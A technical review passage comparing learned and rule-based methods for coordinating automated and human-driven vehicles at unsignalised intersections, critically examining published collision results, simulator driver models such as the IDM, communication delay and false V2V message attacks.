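*Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) describes a protocol for two self-driving cars. Each car announces its route and expected arrival time before it reaches the point where it could no longer stop. Until it has the other car's announcement and confirmation that its own was received, it slows down enough to stop before the shared area. The car with the earlier arrival time then goes first, and fixed identity numbers break ties.

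Under this protocol, B would have started braking at 18 m because it lacked A's announcement, so the lost message would have caused a delay instead of a crash. Dresner and Stone's reservations follow the same principle. In SIGN-MAPPO, a CAV keeps the last proposal it received, and Fan and colleagues do not specify when it discards an old one. However, Savic and colleagues' protocol covers only two cars, which must have detected each other by radio beforehand. It does not help with mixed traffic, because human-driven cars never send announcements.

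### Results against always going

Fan and colleagues tested SIGN-MAPPO in SUMO with 90 vehicles per episode. Half were CAVs, and the rest were human-driven vehicles split equally among hesitant, normal and aggressive driving styles. Each method ran for 45 episodes, or 4,050 vehicles. The collision rate is the share of vehicles involved in a collision, and the crossing time is averaged over the vehicles that finished.

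| Method | Vehicles that finished | Vehicles in collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-traffic controller (an earlier learned system) | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.9 s |
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.3 s |
| Rule based on arrival times | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.5 s |
| First-come-first-served | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.2 s |
| MAPPO with an ordinary network | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.1 s |
| MAPPO with attention | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.0 s |
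| Always go | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.4 s |

SIGN-MAPPO's collision rate corresponds to about four vehicles and the arrival-time rule's to about eight, so the test does not show which is safer. The difference in crossing time is much clearer. The average makes the fastest methods look better than they were, because it leaves out vehicles that never finished, which were more than a quarter of the vehicles under those methods. A vehicle could also collide and still finish, as some did under the arrival-time rule, where every vehicle finished.

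In the always-go control, every CAV at the head of its lane goes, with no policy and no arbitration. MAPPO with attention did no better than this on collisions, so learning from rewards did not by itself produce safe crossing here. But because the control removes both the policy and the arbitration, it cannot separate their effects. Fan and colleagues did not test a version in which every CAV proposes "go" and the full arbitration rule decides, which would have separated them.

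Their training data show that, by the end of training, the check was changing 20 to 25 percent of all proposals, and CAVs carried out "go" in about 12 to 15 percent of decisions. Since the rule changes "go" to "stop" and never the reverse, it must have rejected between 57 and 68 percent of the proposals to go. Many of these came from the same waiting vehicles, which can propose "go" ten times a second, so the rejection rate is not the share of encounters that were dangerous. It shows that the policy had not learned to propose only what the rule would allow.

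Removing the exchange of proposals raised the collision rate from 0.10 to 1.22 percent, or from about 4 vehicles to 49, and reduced the share that finished to 90.77 percent. Each CAV then considered only its own request, which largely disabled the part of the check that keeps CAVs apart. The collision rate was still far below the 6.56 percent for always going, and the policy and the check on human-driven vehicles must together account for that difference.

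The estimates of human intentions had a smaller effect. In traffic where 65 percent of the human drivers were hesitant, removing the estimates raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.34 percent and the average crossing time from 43.9 to 49.9 s. The check also changed half of all proposals, up from 35 percent. This comparison is the best evidence that learning contributes to safety in SIGN-MAPPO, because the check stayed in place and only the policy's information changed.

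The network correctly classified 89.87 percent of drivers as aggressive or not. Labeling every driver "not aggressive" would have been right 91 percent of the time, since the published rates imply that only about 167 of the 1,954 samples came from aggressive drivers. However, the network identified two thirds of the aggressive drivers, while that constant label would have identified none. It also detected 89 percent of the cases in which a vehicle was about to enter the intersection.

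The check also depends on human drivers continuing to move roughly as they have been. In a stress test with heavy traffic, 70 percent aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres such as emergency braking, 8.42 percent of vehicles collided, compared with 0.10 percent in heavy traffic without these changes.

### How much delay and loss the tests covered

Fan and colleagues delayed the vehicle data by 30 to 180 ms and, in separate tests, dropped 10 to 50 percent of it. Crossing times rose by one to two standard deviations, but collision and completion rates barely changed. They then delayed or dropped the proposals over the same ranges, with the vehicle data delayed by 60 ms and 3 percent of it missing. Delaying the proposals changed each measure by no more than about a third of a standard deviation, and dropping them also had little effect.

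These ranges are narrow in terms of distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.5 m in 180 ms, and the delay lasts less than two decision steps. Even heavy random loss rarely causes long gaps between updates. If the radio drops half of all messages independently, the chance that a CAV receives no update for a full second is about 1 in 1,000. A lorry that blocks the signal for several seconds would be a harder test.

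Measuring changes in standard deviations could hide an increase in collisions, because the standard deviation of a rare event is large compared with its average. If the four vehicles in the main test had two collisions in separate episodes, the standard deviation across episodes would be about 0.46 percentage points. Tripling the collision rate to 0.30 percent would then change it by less than half a standard deviation.

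Training can also prepare vehicles for late data. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the radio delay between their one-tenth-scale cars and reproduced it in CARLA, as both a fixed and a varying delay, so that the policies learned from data as old as they would receive on the hardware. A CBF filter then corrected the policies' actions and kept larger distances from neighbours to allow for the delay.

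How much larger these distances must be depends on how the filter uses a record. A car moving at 10 m/s is 2 m from where it was 0.2 s ago. If the filter projects the car forward at its last known speed, the error is 0.12 m, even if the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since then. This works only if the record has an accurate timestamp and the filter can put an upper limit on the delay, which it can't do when a message is lost.

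### Potential games

*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) starts from a planner that treats driving as a potential game. In such a game, a single function called the potential rises whenever a player improves its own payoff by changing only its own action. The actions with the highest potential therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and a planner can search for one maximum instead of working out how every vehicle responds to every other.

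The earlier payoff table for two CAVs describes a potential game. We can set the potential of "both go" to 0. If A yields instead, its payoff rises by 335, from −300 to 35, so "A yields, B goes" has a potential of 335. The same calculation for B gives 335 for "A goes, B yields". If A then yields too, its payoff drops by 30, from 50 to 20, so "both yield" has a potential of 305. The potential is highest when exactly one vehicle goes, but it is the same whichever one goes. A potential game therefore makes the vehicles' goals compatible but does not determine which goes first.

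The planner builds on the version in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a field test. That version weights each vehicle by its contribution to the group's result and adjusts its estimates of human drivers' preferences as it observes them. It also assumes that V2V gives accurate positions and speeds for any nearby vehicle, but a human-driven vehicle without a transmitter cannot supply them.

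CoopDistill uses a simpler version. Every 0.5 s, the planner computes accelerations for all CAVs over the next 4 s along fixed paths. It favours acceleration, but adjusts this preference for nearby conflicts and expected arrival order. If a CAV has to stop before an occupied conflict area, the planner limits how far it may travel. If the area is unoccupied, the vehicle expected to arrive first has priority.

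The game plays a smaller part in this than you would expect from the name. During each calculation, the planner holds the conflict terms fixed at their current values, so each CAV's payoff depends only on its own accelerations, and the result is an equilibrium almost by definition. The expected arrival order and the stopping limits coordinate the vehicles, much like a set of priority rules.

### Learned corrections and two short simulations

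The planner cannot change vehicles' paths, so it can leave them blocking one another. A policy trained with MAPPO therefore proposes corrections to the plan. For each CAV, the policy can change the acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², shift the arrival at the next conflict by up to 1 s, and move the path sideways by up to 3 m. For example, a CAV 20 m from a conflict and moving at 5 m/s will arrive in 4 s, so to arrive a second later it aims for 4 m/s.

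Before training, Fang and colleagues ran the planner alone on 120 scenes and kept the 32 with the worst results. These hard scenes made up a quarter of the training episodes at first and half by the end.

On the road, a program called the selector makes two copies of the current traffic state and simulates 3 s from each. In one copy, the CAVs carry out the corrected actions for the first 0.5 s. In the other, they carry out the planner's. The planner then takes over in both. The selector accepts the corrections if:

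- no CAV collides, leaves the road or exceeds its physical limits in the simulation,
- no collision between human-driven vehicles occurs that the planner's simulation would have avoided, and
- the traffic ends up at least as far along as under the planner.

Progress is 10 times the share of vehicles that have cleared the intersection, minus the average distance in metres the vehicles still have to travel. Suppose the corrections get one of eight vehicles through and leave an average of 24 m to travel, while the planner gets none through and leaves 23.5 m. The corrections score −22.75 and the planner scores −23.5, so the selector accepts the corrections.

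The selector checks all CAVs' actions together, so it can detect corrections that are safe individually but unsafe in combination, provided the collision falls within the 3 s it simulates. In the opening example, the time slots overlap only after 4 s, so the first simulation would miss the conflict and a later one would need to detect it. If any CAV collides in the simulation of the corrections, the selector rejects them for every CAV, including those far from the conflict. Checking the actions together requires either one computer to decide for all CAVs or every CAV to run the same calculation on identical data. Fang and colleagues did not test delayed or lost messages.

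The fallback has no guarantee like the BH-CBF filter's. If the corrections fail, the CAVs carry out the planner's actions even when the planner's simulation ends in a collision. Neither simulation has to end in a state from which the vehicles can stop safely.

### What learning adds in CoopDistill

The intersection tests used six to eight vehicles and ran 120 episodes at each of four CAV shares, from 25 to 100 percent. An episode succeeds if every vehicle gets through without a collision or an invalid movement. The collision column counts episodes in which a CAV collided.

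| Method | Successful episodes | Episodes with a CAV collision | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoopDistill | 89.0% | 0.0% | 10.6 s |
| Planner alone | 86.9% | 0.0% | 11.5 s |
| MAPPO | 78.5% | 0.8% | 11.8 s |
| Auction for reservations | 78.5% | 0.0% | 13.6 s |
| Planner based on bargaining | 77.1% | 0.0% | 13.0 s |
| Multi-agent Q-learning | 74.8% | 0.6% | 14.0 s |
| First-come-first-served | 60.0% | 0.0% | 16.1 s |

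The planner had no CAV collisions even without learning, and neither did the other three methods based on rules or planning. Learning therefore did not make CoopDistill safer than its own planner, but it added about ten successful episodes out of 480 and shortened the delay by 7 percent. Learning helped more at a roundabout, where changing paths is more useful, and raised the success rate there from 71.7 to 98.8 percent.

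MAPPO's 0.8 percent is four episodes. MAPPO had neither the planner nor the selector, so this comparison does not show which of them prevented such collisions in CoopDistill. The experiments that removed parts of the system do not show this either, because they all kept the selector. Fang and colleagues removed the hard scenes, or had the policy choose whole actions instead of corrections, and none of these versions had a CAV collision. At the intersection, the full system succeeded in 40 of 48 validation episodes and the version that chose whole actions succeeded in 33, so corrections to a plan are easier to learn. Running the learned corrections with the selector switched off would have shown how dangerous they are.

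Across the three road types, the selector accepted 69 percent of the learned proposals. It rejects even safe proposals if they would slow traffic, so a rejected proposal was not necessarily dangerous.

The collision figure excludes collisions between two human-driven vehicles. These collisions make an episode unsuccessful, but so does a vehicle running out of time, and the paper does not report the two separately. A CAV that brakes abruptly could therefore cause two human-driven vehicles behind it to collide without the collision appearing in the collision column.

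The selection of test scenes also affects the comparison with the planner. For most of the intersection tests, Fang and colleagues ran the planner on 360 scenes, aimed to include 24 that it failed, and filled the rest of the test set with the scenes where it took longest to succeed. They did not use the learned policy's results to choose scenes. But selecting scenes for the planner's failures leaves more room for any other method to improve on it, and the planner would succeed more often in ordinary traffic.

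Both simulations in the selector use the same model of how human drivers respond. Fang and colleagues do not explicitly say that the test simulator uses this model too, but it very probably does, since the selector works on copies of the simulator's state and they leave uncertain driver responses to future work. If so, the selector tests each action on the same artificial drivers that the CAVs will meet. A real driver may not yield when the model predicts it, and the absence of collisions does not show how the selector would perform in that case.

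### MA-GA-DDPG, an earlier check on human drivers

*Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (Liu, Hang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, MA-GA-DDPG, which combines an attention-based policy with a "safety inspector". The same advantage is more explicit here, because the inspector predicts the simulated human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same car-following model that controls them in the simulation.

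The name also refers to level-*k* games, in which a level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and each further level responds to the one below. The "game prior" in MA-GA-DDPG is a priority order. The method adds up the attention that all CAVs' networks give to each vehicle and ranks the vehicles by the total, without computing best responses. The networks learn attention weights that help them choose actions, so nothing in training requires the order to match a sensible right of way.

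The inspector checks the CAVs in this order and predicts traffic five steps ahead, using the other CAVs' trajectories from V2V messages. If a CAV's action would lead to a conflict, the inspector replaces that action with the one that leaves the fewest conflict points across the scene. This is a replacement method like those described earlier, but even the best available action may end in a collision.

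In 100 random scenarios with four CAVs, all four arrived without a collision 44 percent of the time with the basic learning method, 72 percent with attention added, and 86 percent with attention and the inspector. When the controllers ran on automotive computers, with the traffic still simulated, the figure was 83.1 percent.

By this measure, attention added twice as much as the inspector, but the gap between vehicles grew more when the inspector was added. In traffic with mixed driving styles, the average time between one vehicle leaving a conflict point and the next arriving was 1.72 s with the basic method, 1.96 s with attention and 3.59 s with both. The policy also learned from the inspector's corrected actions during training, and Liu and colleagues did not switch the inspector off afterwards, so the results don't separate its effect on the road from its effect on learning.

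Even with the right model for predicting human drivers, 14 of 100 scenarios still failed. The prediction covers only a few steps, and the inspector does not require the CAVs to be able to stop at the end of it.

### False messages

A late or lost message leaves a vehicle with outdated data, but a false message can be recent, complete and correctly signed. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, point out that a digital signature proves who sent a message and that no one has altered it, but an authorised sender can still report a false position or speed.

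They built a simulator in which vehicles react to such messages. It uses SUMO to simulate the traffic and a separate program to simulate the radio, and it offers 76 kinds of attack in nine groups. In each one-hour run with 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. These vehicles followed fixed rules, not learned policies.

Without attacks there were 66 collisions. False speed reports raised the number to 105. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported that it was moving at 46 m/s. The vehicle behind accelerated from almost a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

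The runs with each of the other eight groups of attacks had between 60 and 76 collisions. The run with all nine groups together had 66, the same as the run without attacks. Gaber and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of a few collisions could be chance. The 66 collisions without attacks also show that the vehicles were already poorly protected. SUMO's safe following speed was switched off whenever a vehicle was acting on a message. In the run with false speeds, only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a vehicle that was acting on a false message at the time.

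False information can also spread through honest vehicles. In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the vehicle behind it began to move. That vehicle truthfully broadcast its movement, and a third vehicle started to move in response. Checking the third vehicle's incoming messages would have revealed nothing wrong.

Fan and colleagues tested delayed and lost messages but not false ones. Under their rule, a CAV that exaggerated its waiting time and always requested "go" could keep conflicting CAVs waiting at the line. A CAV that broadcast "stop" and then entered the intersection would be more dangerous, because the others would leave its request out of the ranking, as B did with A's in the lost-message example. In CoopDistill, a false position would start both simulations from the wrong state, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

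One defence is to keep a record of how far each vehicle can be trusted. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, consider an attacker who registers fake vehicles with the roadside coordinator of an intersection without traffic lights. The coordinator checks whether each vehicle's reports obey the laws of motion and the rules of the intersection, whether its starting position makes sense, and whether the CAVs that should have it in view actually detect it. Its trust score is

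R / (R + P + *h*)

where R is the accumulated evidence in its favour, P the evidence against it and *h* a constant that keeps new vehicles from gaining trust at once. With R = 8, P = 0 and *h* = 2, the score is 0.8. One serious violation that adds 10 to P halves it to 0.4. Older evidence gradually loses weight.

The score matters because each CAV normally keeps clear only of the vehicle just before it in the queue for each conflict point. If that vehicle is fake, the CAV has no instruction to avoid the real vehicle before it. The 2023 scheme therefore searches back through the queue to the first trusted vehicle and adds a CBF condition for every vehicle on the way. This keeps the CAV clear of real vehicles that come before fake ones in the queue, but the CAV must also give way to the fakes until the coordinator changes the crossing order. Ahmad and colleagues use controllers with no learned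 policy, and they assume that the coordinator is honest and that attackers do not try to crash into anyone.

Such checks are better at catching implausible reports than small errors. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) considers an attacker who intercepts messages between CAVs and a roadside unit and adds a limited bias to the data to avoid detection. The BH-CBF filter requires only 10 cm of clearance, so a reported position that is wrong by half a metre could hide a collision.

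## Human drivers in the simulations and the collision results

Human drivers send no messages, so a CAV has to act on what they do. In a simulation, a program controls the human drivers, and any collision result for mixed traffic depends on that program as well as on the learned policy. Popular simulators, including SUMO and CARLA, typically model human drivers with simple rules or replay recorded trips, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

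### A formula for following the car ahead

The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates a driver's acceleration from the car's speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and Δv, the speed at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/s)²]

G = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The driver wants to travel at speed v₀ and keep a gap of G, which is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a comfortable time T, and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead. The maximum acceleration is *a*, and *b* is the driver's comfortable braking rate.

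Suppose a driver is moving at 10 m/s and wants to drive at 15 m/s, but the car 20 m ahead is moving at 8 m/s. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and *a* and *b* both 2 m/s², the desired gap is 2 + 15 + 5 = 22 m. The acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.20 − 1.21), or about −0.8 m/s², so the driver brakes gently. On an empty road the same driver would accelerate at 1.6 m/s².

The formula has no term for a car on a crossing route. If this driver is 30 m from the stop line with an empty lane ahead, the model accelerates at 1.6 m/s² regardless of what a CAV approaching from the side does. To make the driver yield, the simulation needs another rule, such as one that places an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, in which case the same formula gives −2.3 m/s². SUMO has its own right-of-way rules, which a study can leave on or switch off, so a paper that describes its human drivers only as "following the IDM"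 omits what matters most at an intersection, which is whether those drivers yield to crossing traffic.

Many studies vary the drivers by changing the numbers in the formula. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard mixture of 20 percent aggressive, 60 percent normal and 20 percent cautious drivers. The aggressive drivers follow more closely and change lanes more often. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) gives human drivers a following time of 1.5 s and CAVs 0.8 s. These settings do not determine whether a driver will pull out in front of a CAV. Such sudden manoeuvres can matter far more, as in SIGN-MAPPO's stress test, where 8.42 percent of vehicles collided. Rahmani and colleagues write that the IDM reproduces overall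 traffic patterns but poorly captures how much individual drivers vary.

### Recordings and learned drivers

Replaying recorded trips gives the simulated drivers real human behaviour, but only the behaviour that fitted the original scene. A recorded car keeps to its path and timing whatever the vehicle under test does. If that vehicle brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind may run into it. Replay can also hide collisions, because a recorded driver who waited at a junction will wait in every replay, even if a real driver would not have let the vehicle cut in front.

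In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) deal with the unfair collisions by counting "at-fault" ones separately. The tested vehicle is at fault if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it. This excludes most rear-end crashes caused by the replay, but it cannot correct for recorded drivers who are too accommodating.

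Self-play produces simulated drivers that do react, because every car runs a copy of the policy in training. They learn to avoid one another, but not necessarily in the way people do. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human data. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. In each, the two would have collided if both had kept their speed.

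There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The reward contained no penalty for crossing a stop line without yielding, so the cars had used something else to determine who went first. This works when both cars run the same policy. But a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way, and a side-road car that relied on them doing so could cause a crash.

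Cornelisse and colleagues tie self-play to a small amount of human driving. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a network called the anchor to imitate recorded human drivers. Thirty minutes of data come from 200 scenes of 9 s each.
2. They train the driving policy by self-play with PPO. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An extra loss pulls the policy towards the anchor in the situations it encounters.

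The extra loss is 0.075 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is the sum, over all actions, of the anchor's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability to the policy's. Suppose the anchor brakes with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise keeps going. If the policy brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.19 and the loss is 0.014. If it brakes only 10 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.36 and the loss is 0.10. The policy can still learn to depart from human habits if the gain in reward outweighs this loss.

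They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers more than intersections. The cars exchange no messages. The imitation model in the table is SMART, a larger network trained on the whole dataset.

| Training | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Collisions among copies of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 0.2% |
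| Imitation of the whole dataset | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| One learning car among replayed cars | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% |

The human data also made the remaining crashes less severe. The share with a speed change above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. The policy yielded more at intersections and took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play.

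The policies trained against replayed traffic had the lowest collision rate with replayed traffic, but they did worse among copies of themselves. A low collision rate in a simulator therefore partly measures how closely the test drivers resemble the training drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often. In those scenes, the at-fault collision rate with human data rose from 0.7 percent to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, although some of these collisions were nearly impossible to avoid.

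Other ways of mixing partners have had less effect. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained among up to ten copies of itself, with four IDM cars taking priority for attention, performed about as well as one trained as the only learning car. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to supply a human-like reward during self-play, on the grounds that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

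### Fourteen intersections with more and more robot vehicles

Fan's December 2025 study gives the most detailed collision results for different shares of self-driving vehicles. It uses a SUMO network of 14 intersections and 7,897 vehicles. Fan calls the self-driving ones robot vehicles and describes no messages between them. Some intersections have fixed-time traffic lights, and the rest have none.

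Human-driven vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) everywhere, and so do robot vehicles until they come within 30 m of an intersection. Within that distance, a shared policy chooses whether each robot vehicle stops or goes. The policy's inputs are the queue and delay on each lane and whether the conflict area is occupied. They don't include the speed or distance of individual vehicles, so the policy has little basis for predicting whether a particular driver is about to enter.

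The policy was trained with Rainbow DQN, which estimates the value of each action instead of training a separate actor. Training took 1,000 episodes for each setting, and testing used 100 simulations of 1,000 s each. The table gives the percentage of vehicles involved in at least one collision.

| Intersections without lights | 20% robot vehicles | 40% robot vehicles | 60% robot vehicles | 80% robot vehicles |
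|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 14 | 1.580 | 0.667 | 0.879 | 0.595 |
| 10 of 14 | 1.562 | 1.148 | 0.788 | 0.593 |
| 8 of 14 | 1.484 | 1.950 | 0.634 | 0.884 |
| 6 of 14 | 3.138 | 2.162 | 1.266 | 0.754 |
| 4 of 14 | 3.140 | 3.390 | 2.480 | 1.060 |
| Baseline | 6.890 | 4.430 | 3.920 | 2.820 |

With 12 intersections without traffic lights, the collision rate falls from 1.58 to 0.60 percent, or from about 125 vehicles to 47, as the share of robot vehicles rises from 20 to 80 percent. But as the share rises from 40 to 60 percent, the count increases from about 53 vehicles to 69. The trend also reverses in the layouts with eight and four intersections without lights. With eight, the rate rises, falls and rises again, and with four it rises before it falls.

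Fan concludes that robot vehicles are more effective than traffic lights because the layouts with fewer lights generally have fewer collisions. But this pattern is not consistent. At a share of 60 percent, the collision rate rises from 0.63 percent with eight intersections without lights to 0.88 percent with 12.

The paper does not report how much results varied across the 100 simulations or mention training more than one policy per setting. Averaging over many simulations reduces the effect of random traffic, but if each setting has only one policy, some of the differences could come from luck in training. The reversals and the smaller improvements may therefore mean nothing.

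### What could explain the fall

The baseline's collision rate also falls, from 6.89 to 2.82 percent. That is a 59 percent drop, compared with 62 percent in the layout with 12 intersections without traffic lights. Fan never defines the baseline, so it is unclear whether it uses traffic lights, a different policy or no coordination. Since its collision rate falls as the share of robot vehicles rises, the fall in the other rows may owe little to how the intersections are controlled.

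Collisions may fall as the share of robot vehicles rises because human drivers meet each other less often at the intersection. If vehicles arrive in random order and the share of robot vehicles is *p*, the chance that the vehicles at the head of two conflicting lanes are both human-driven is (1 − p)², which falls from 64 percent at a share of 20 percent to 4 percent at a share of 80 percent. Human-driven cars use only a car-following model, not the stop/go policy, and the paper does not describe a rule for yielding. If simulated people often collide because they lack such a rule, replacing them with anything that stops will reduce collisions. A robot vehicle that stops at the line also holds back every human-driven car behind it.

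Fan repeated the experiment with less traffic, 5,911 vehicles, and the collision rate rose in seven of the 20 combinations of layout and share of robot vehicles. The lowest rate was 0.118 percent, or about seven vehicles, in the layout with 12 intersections without lights and 60 percent robot vehicles. A further experiment replaced every left turn with a straight crossing, which should remove many conflicts. The rate fell in 14 combinations but rose at all four shares in the layout with ten intersections without lights. In that layout, it more than doubled with 80 percent robot vehicles, from 0.593 to 1.330 percent.

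There are also mismatches between the text and the tables:

- The description of the experiment lists shares of 25, 40, 60 and 80 percent, but the tables start at 20.
- The text gives the lowest rate with full traffic as 0.595 percent, in the layout with ten intersections without lights. In the table, that layout has 0.593 percent, and 0.595 belongs to the layout with 12.
- The rate divides the number of vehicles in collisions by the number that "successfully departed from the network". In SUMO, a vehicle departs when it enters the simulation. If Fan instead counted only vehicles that had left the network, those still stuck in a queue at the end would be missing from the total.

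All these rates are very high compared with real traffic. At 0.595 percent per trip, someone making two such trips a day would be in a collision about every 12 weeks, and at the baseline's 6.89 percent, about once a week. Fan cites more than 2.7 million U.S. traffic injuries a year, about one for every 125 residents. The simulated rates and the injury figure measure different things, because most collisions injure nobody and SUMO's default settings can count cars that merely come too close. But even the best rate in the table would be unacceptable in real traffic, so the results can at most be used to compare simulated arrangements with each other.

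### Other studies that vary the CAV share

Few of the other studies show how the collision rate changes when only the share of CAVs varies. HARL had one mixture, with 80 percent human-driven vehicles. CoopDistill had no CAV collisions at any CAV share from 25 to 100 percent, so its collision results show no trend. Some studies include human-driven vehicles but don't measure collisions. In *Coordination for Complex Road Conditions at Unsignalized Intersections*, by Chen, Zhu and Su, two or three learning vehicles cross with one human-driven car in CARLA, and the results consist of example trajectories.

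Sekar and Nezamoddini simulated a four-way intersection with traffic lights and three lanes on each approach. Their policy controls the timing of the lights and which lanes CAVs and human-driven vehicles may use. They measured delay and "safety violations", which combine red-light running, short times to collision and hard braking, but did not count collisions.

| CAV share | Total delay | Safety violations |
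|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,381 s | 5,540 |
| 20% | 2,931 s | 5,025 |
| 40% | 3,207 s | 4,817 |
| 60% | 3,088 s | 4,931 |
| 80% | 3,172 s | 4,990 |
| 100% | 3,307 s | 5,417 |

Violations are lowest when 40 percent of vehicles are CAVs and almost return to their starting level when all of them are. Sekar and Nezamoddini suggest that too much coordination among CAVs may lead to unexpected collective behaviour. The pattern could also be due to chance. Each share had 20 runs, and the number of violations had a standard deviation of roughly 800 to 1,600, so differences of a few hundred between the averages are weak evidence that any one share is best.

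The delay results are also inconsistent. In a comparison with other controllers, the paper reports that delay fell by 65.9 percent when traffic went from no CAVs to all CAVs. In the table above, it fell by only 2 percent.

The 2026 congestion study by Liu and colleagues simulates a road that loses lanes, not an intersection. It measures safety by the probability of a "safety-critical event", which includes collisions, near misses and emergency braking. When the road lost half its lanes, the probability with 40 vehicles and 20 percent CAVs was 8.75 percent, compared with 19 percent when all the drivers were human. With 30 vehicles and 30 percent CAVs, it was 20 percent, the same as with only human drivers. The number of vehicles changed along with the CAV share, so these results cannot isolate the effect of adding CAVs.

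When 40 percent of the human drivers in the simulations were aggressive, the learned policy was less safe than SUMO's fixed rules for cooperative driving. The probability of a collision was 8 percent with the learned policy and 3.2 percent with the fixed rules, although CAVs drove slightly more slowly under the fixed rules.

Liu and colleagues also switched on a SUMO safety mode that keeps human-driven vehicles from colliding with one another. This setting can determine whether collisions rise or fall as the share of CAVs grows. If human-driven vehicles cannot hit each other, every collision involves a CAV, and replacing human drivers with CAVs can only add kinds of encounter that may end in a collision. Replacing them removes collisions, even with a mediocre CAV policy, if the simulated drivers can collide and have no sensible rule for yielding. A study that varies the share of CAVs therefore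 needs to report this setting so that readers can interpret its results.

### Two readings of the trend

Both Fan's results and the way CAVs communicate support the case that more learned vehicles make mixed traffic safer. CAVs can exchange their plans, while human drivers have to guess each other's, so a higher share of CAVs leaves fewer crossings to guesswork. In all five of Fan's layouts, the collision rate was lower with 80 percent CAVs than with 20 percent, although it changed unevenly in between.

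The opposing argument is that the gain depends on simulated drivers who behave as they did in the policy's training. Under the rewards that Lifshits and colleagues use, a policy learns to go whenever the chance of a collision is below about 4 percent, so it goes if simulated drivers fail to yield 2 percent of the time. The same policy would still go among real drivers who fail to yield 10 percent of the time, because nothing in its training taught it otherwise, and it would have five times as many dangerous encounters.

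Sisask and colleagues' experiments give some support to this view. In training, each simulated driver received a random weight for the collision penalty, so some cared much less about crashing than others. About 19 percent of random pairs would include a driver from the tenth with the lowest weights, but 49 percent of collisions involved one. How much the other driver cared made little difference, so careful driving by one party has a limited effect if the other is careless. When they moved a policy to CARLA, the car it controlled sometimes pulled out to pass another car while a third was approaching. The passing and approaching cars both stopped, and neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles among the reasons for the policy's poor results in CARLA.

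### How people respond to an automated car

Experiments with people can test these assumptions directly. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) analysed a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 licensed drivers from New York City used a steering wheel and pedals to cross a four-way intersection with yield signs. An automated car matched each person's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time.

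There were three versions of the automated car. One never yielded, one always yielded, and one decided using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. All three controlled their speed with the IDM. The table shows how often the person crossed first, calculated from the published trial counts.

| Automated car | Person had right of way | Automated car had right of way | Right of way unclear |
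|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 4 of 74 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Trained on human drivers | 52 of 75 (69%) | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Always yields | 61 of 75 (81%) | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |

Every row used the same car-following model, but the human driver crossed first in 4 to 81 percent of trials, depending on the rule for yielding. Right of way mattered most with the car trained on human drivers and hardly mattered with the car that never yielded.

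People adapted to the assertive car and nearly always let it go first, even when they had the right of way. This suggests that a CAV can often settle the crossing order by committing early, as a Stackelberg leader does. But people still crossed before the assertive car in 10 of 195 trials, so a policy based on the assumption that everyone would wait would have been wrong about 5 percent of the time. The analysis does not count collisions or near misses, so it does not show whether these trials were dangerous. The car that always yielded still went first in 48 of 199 trials, presumably because the person hung back.

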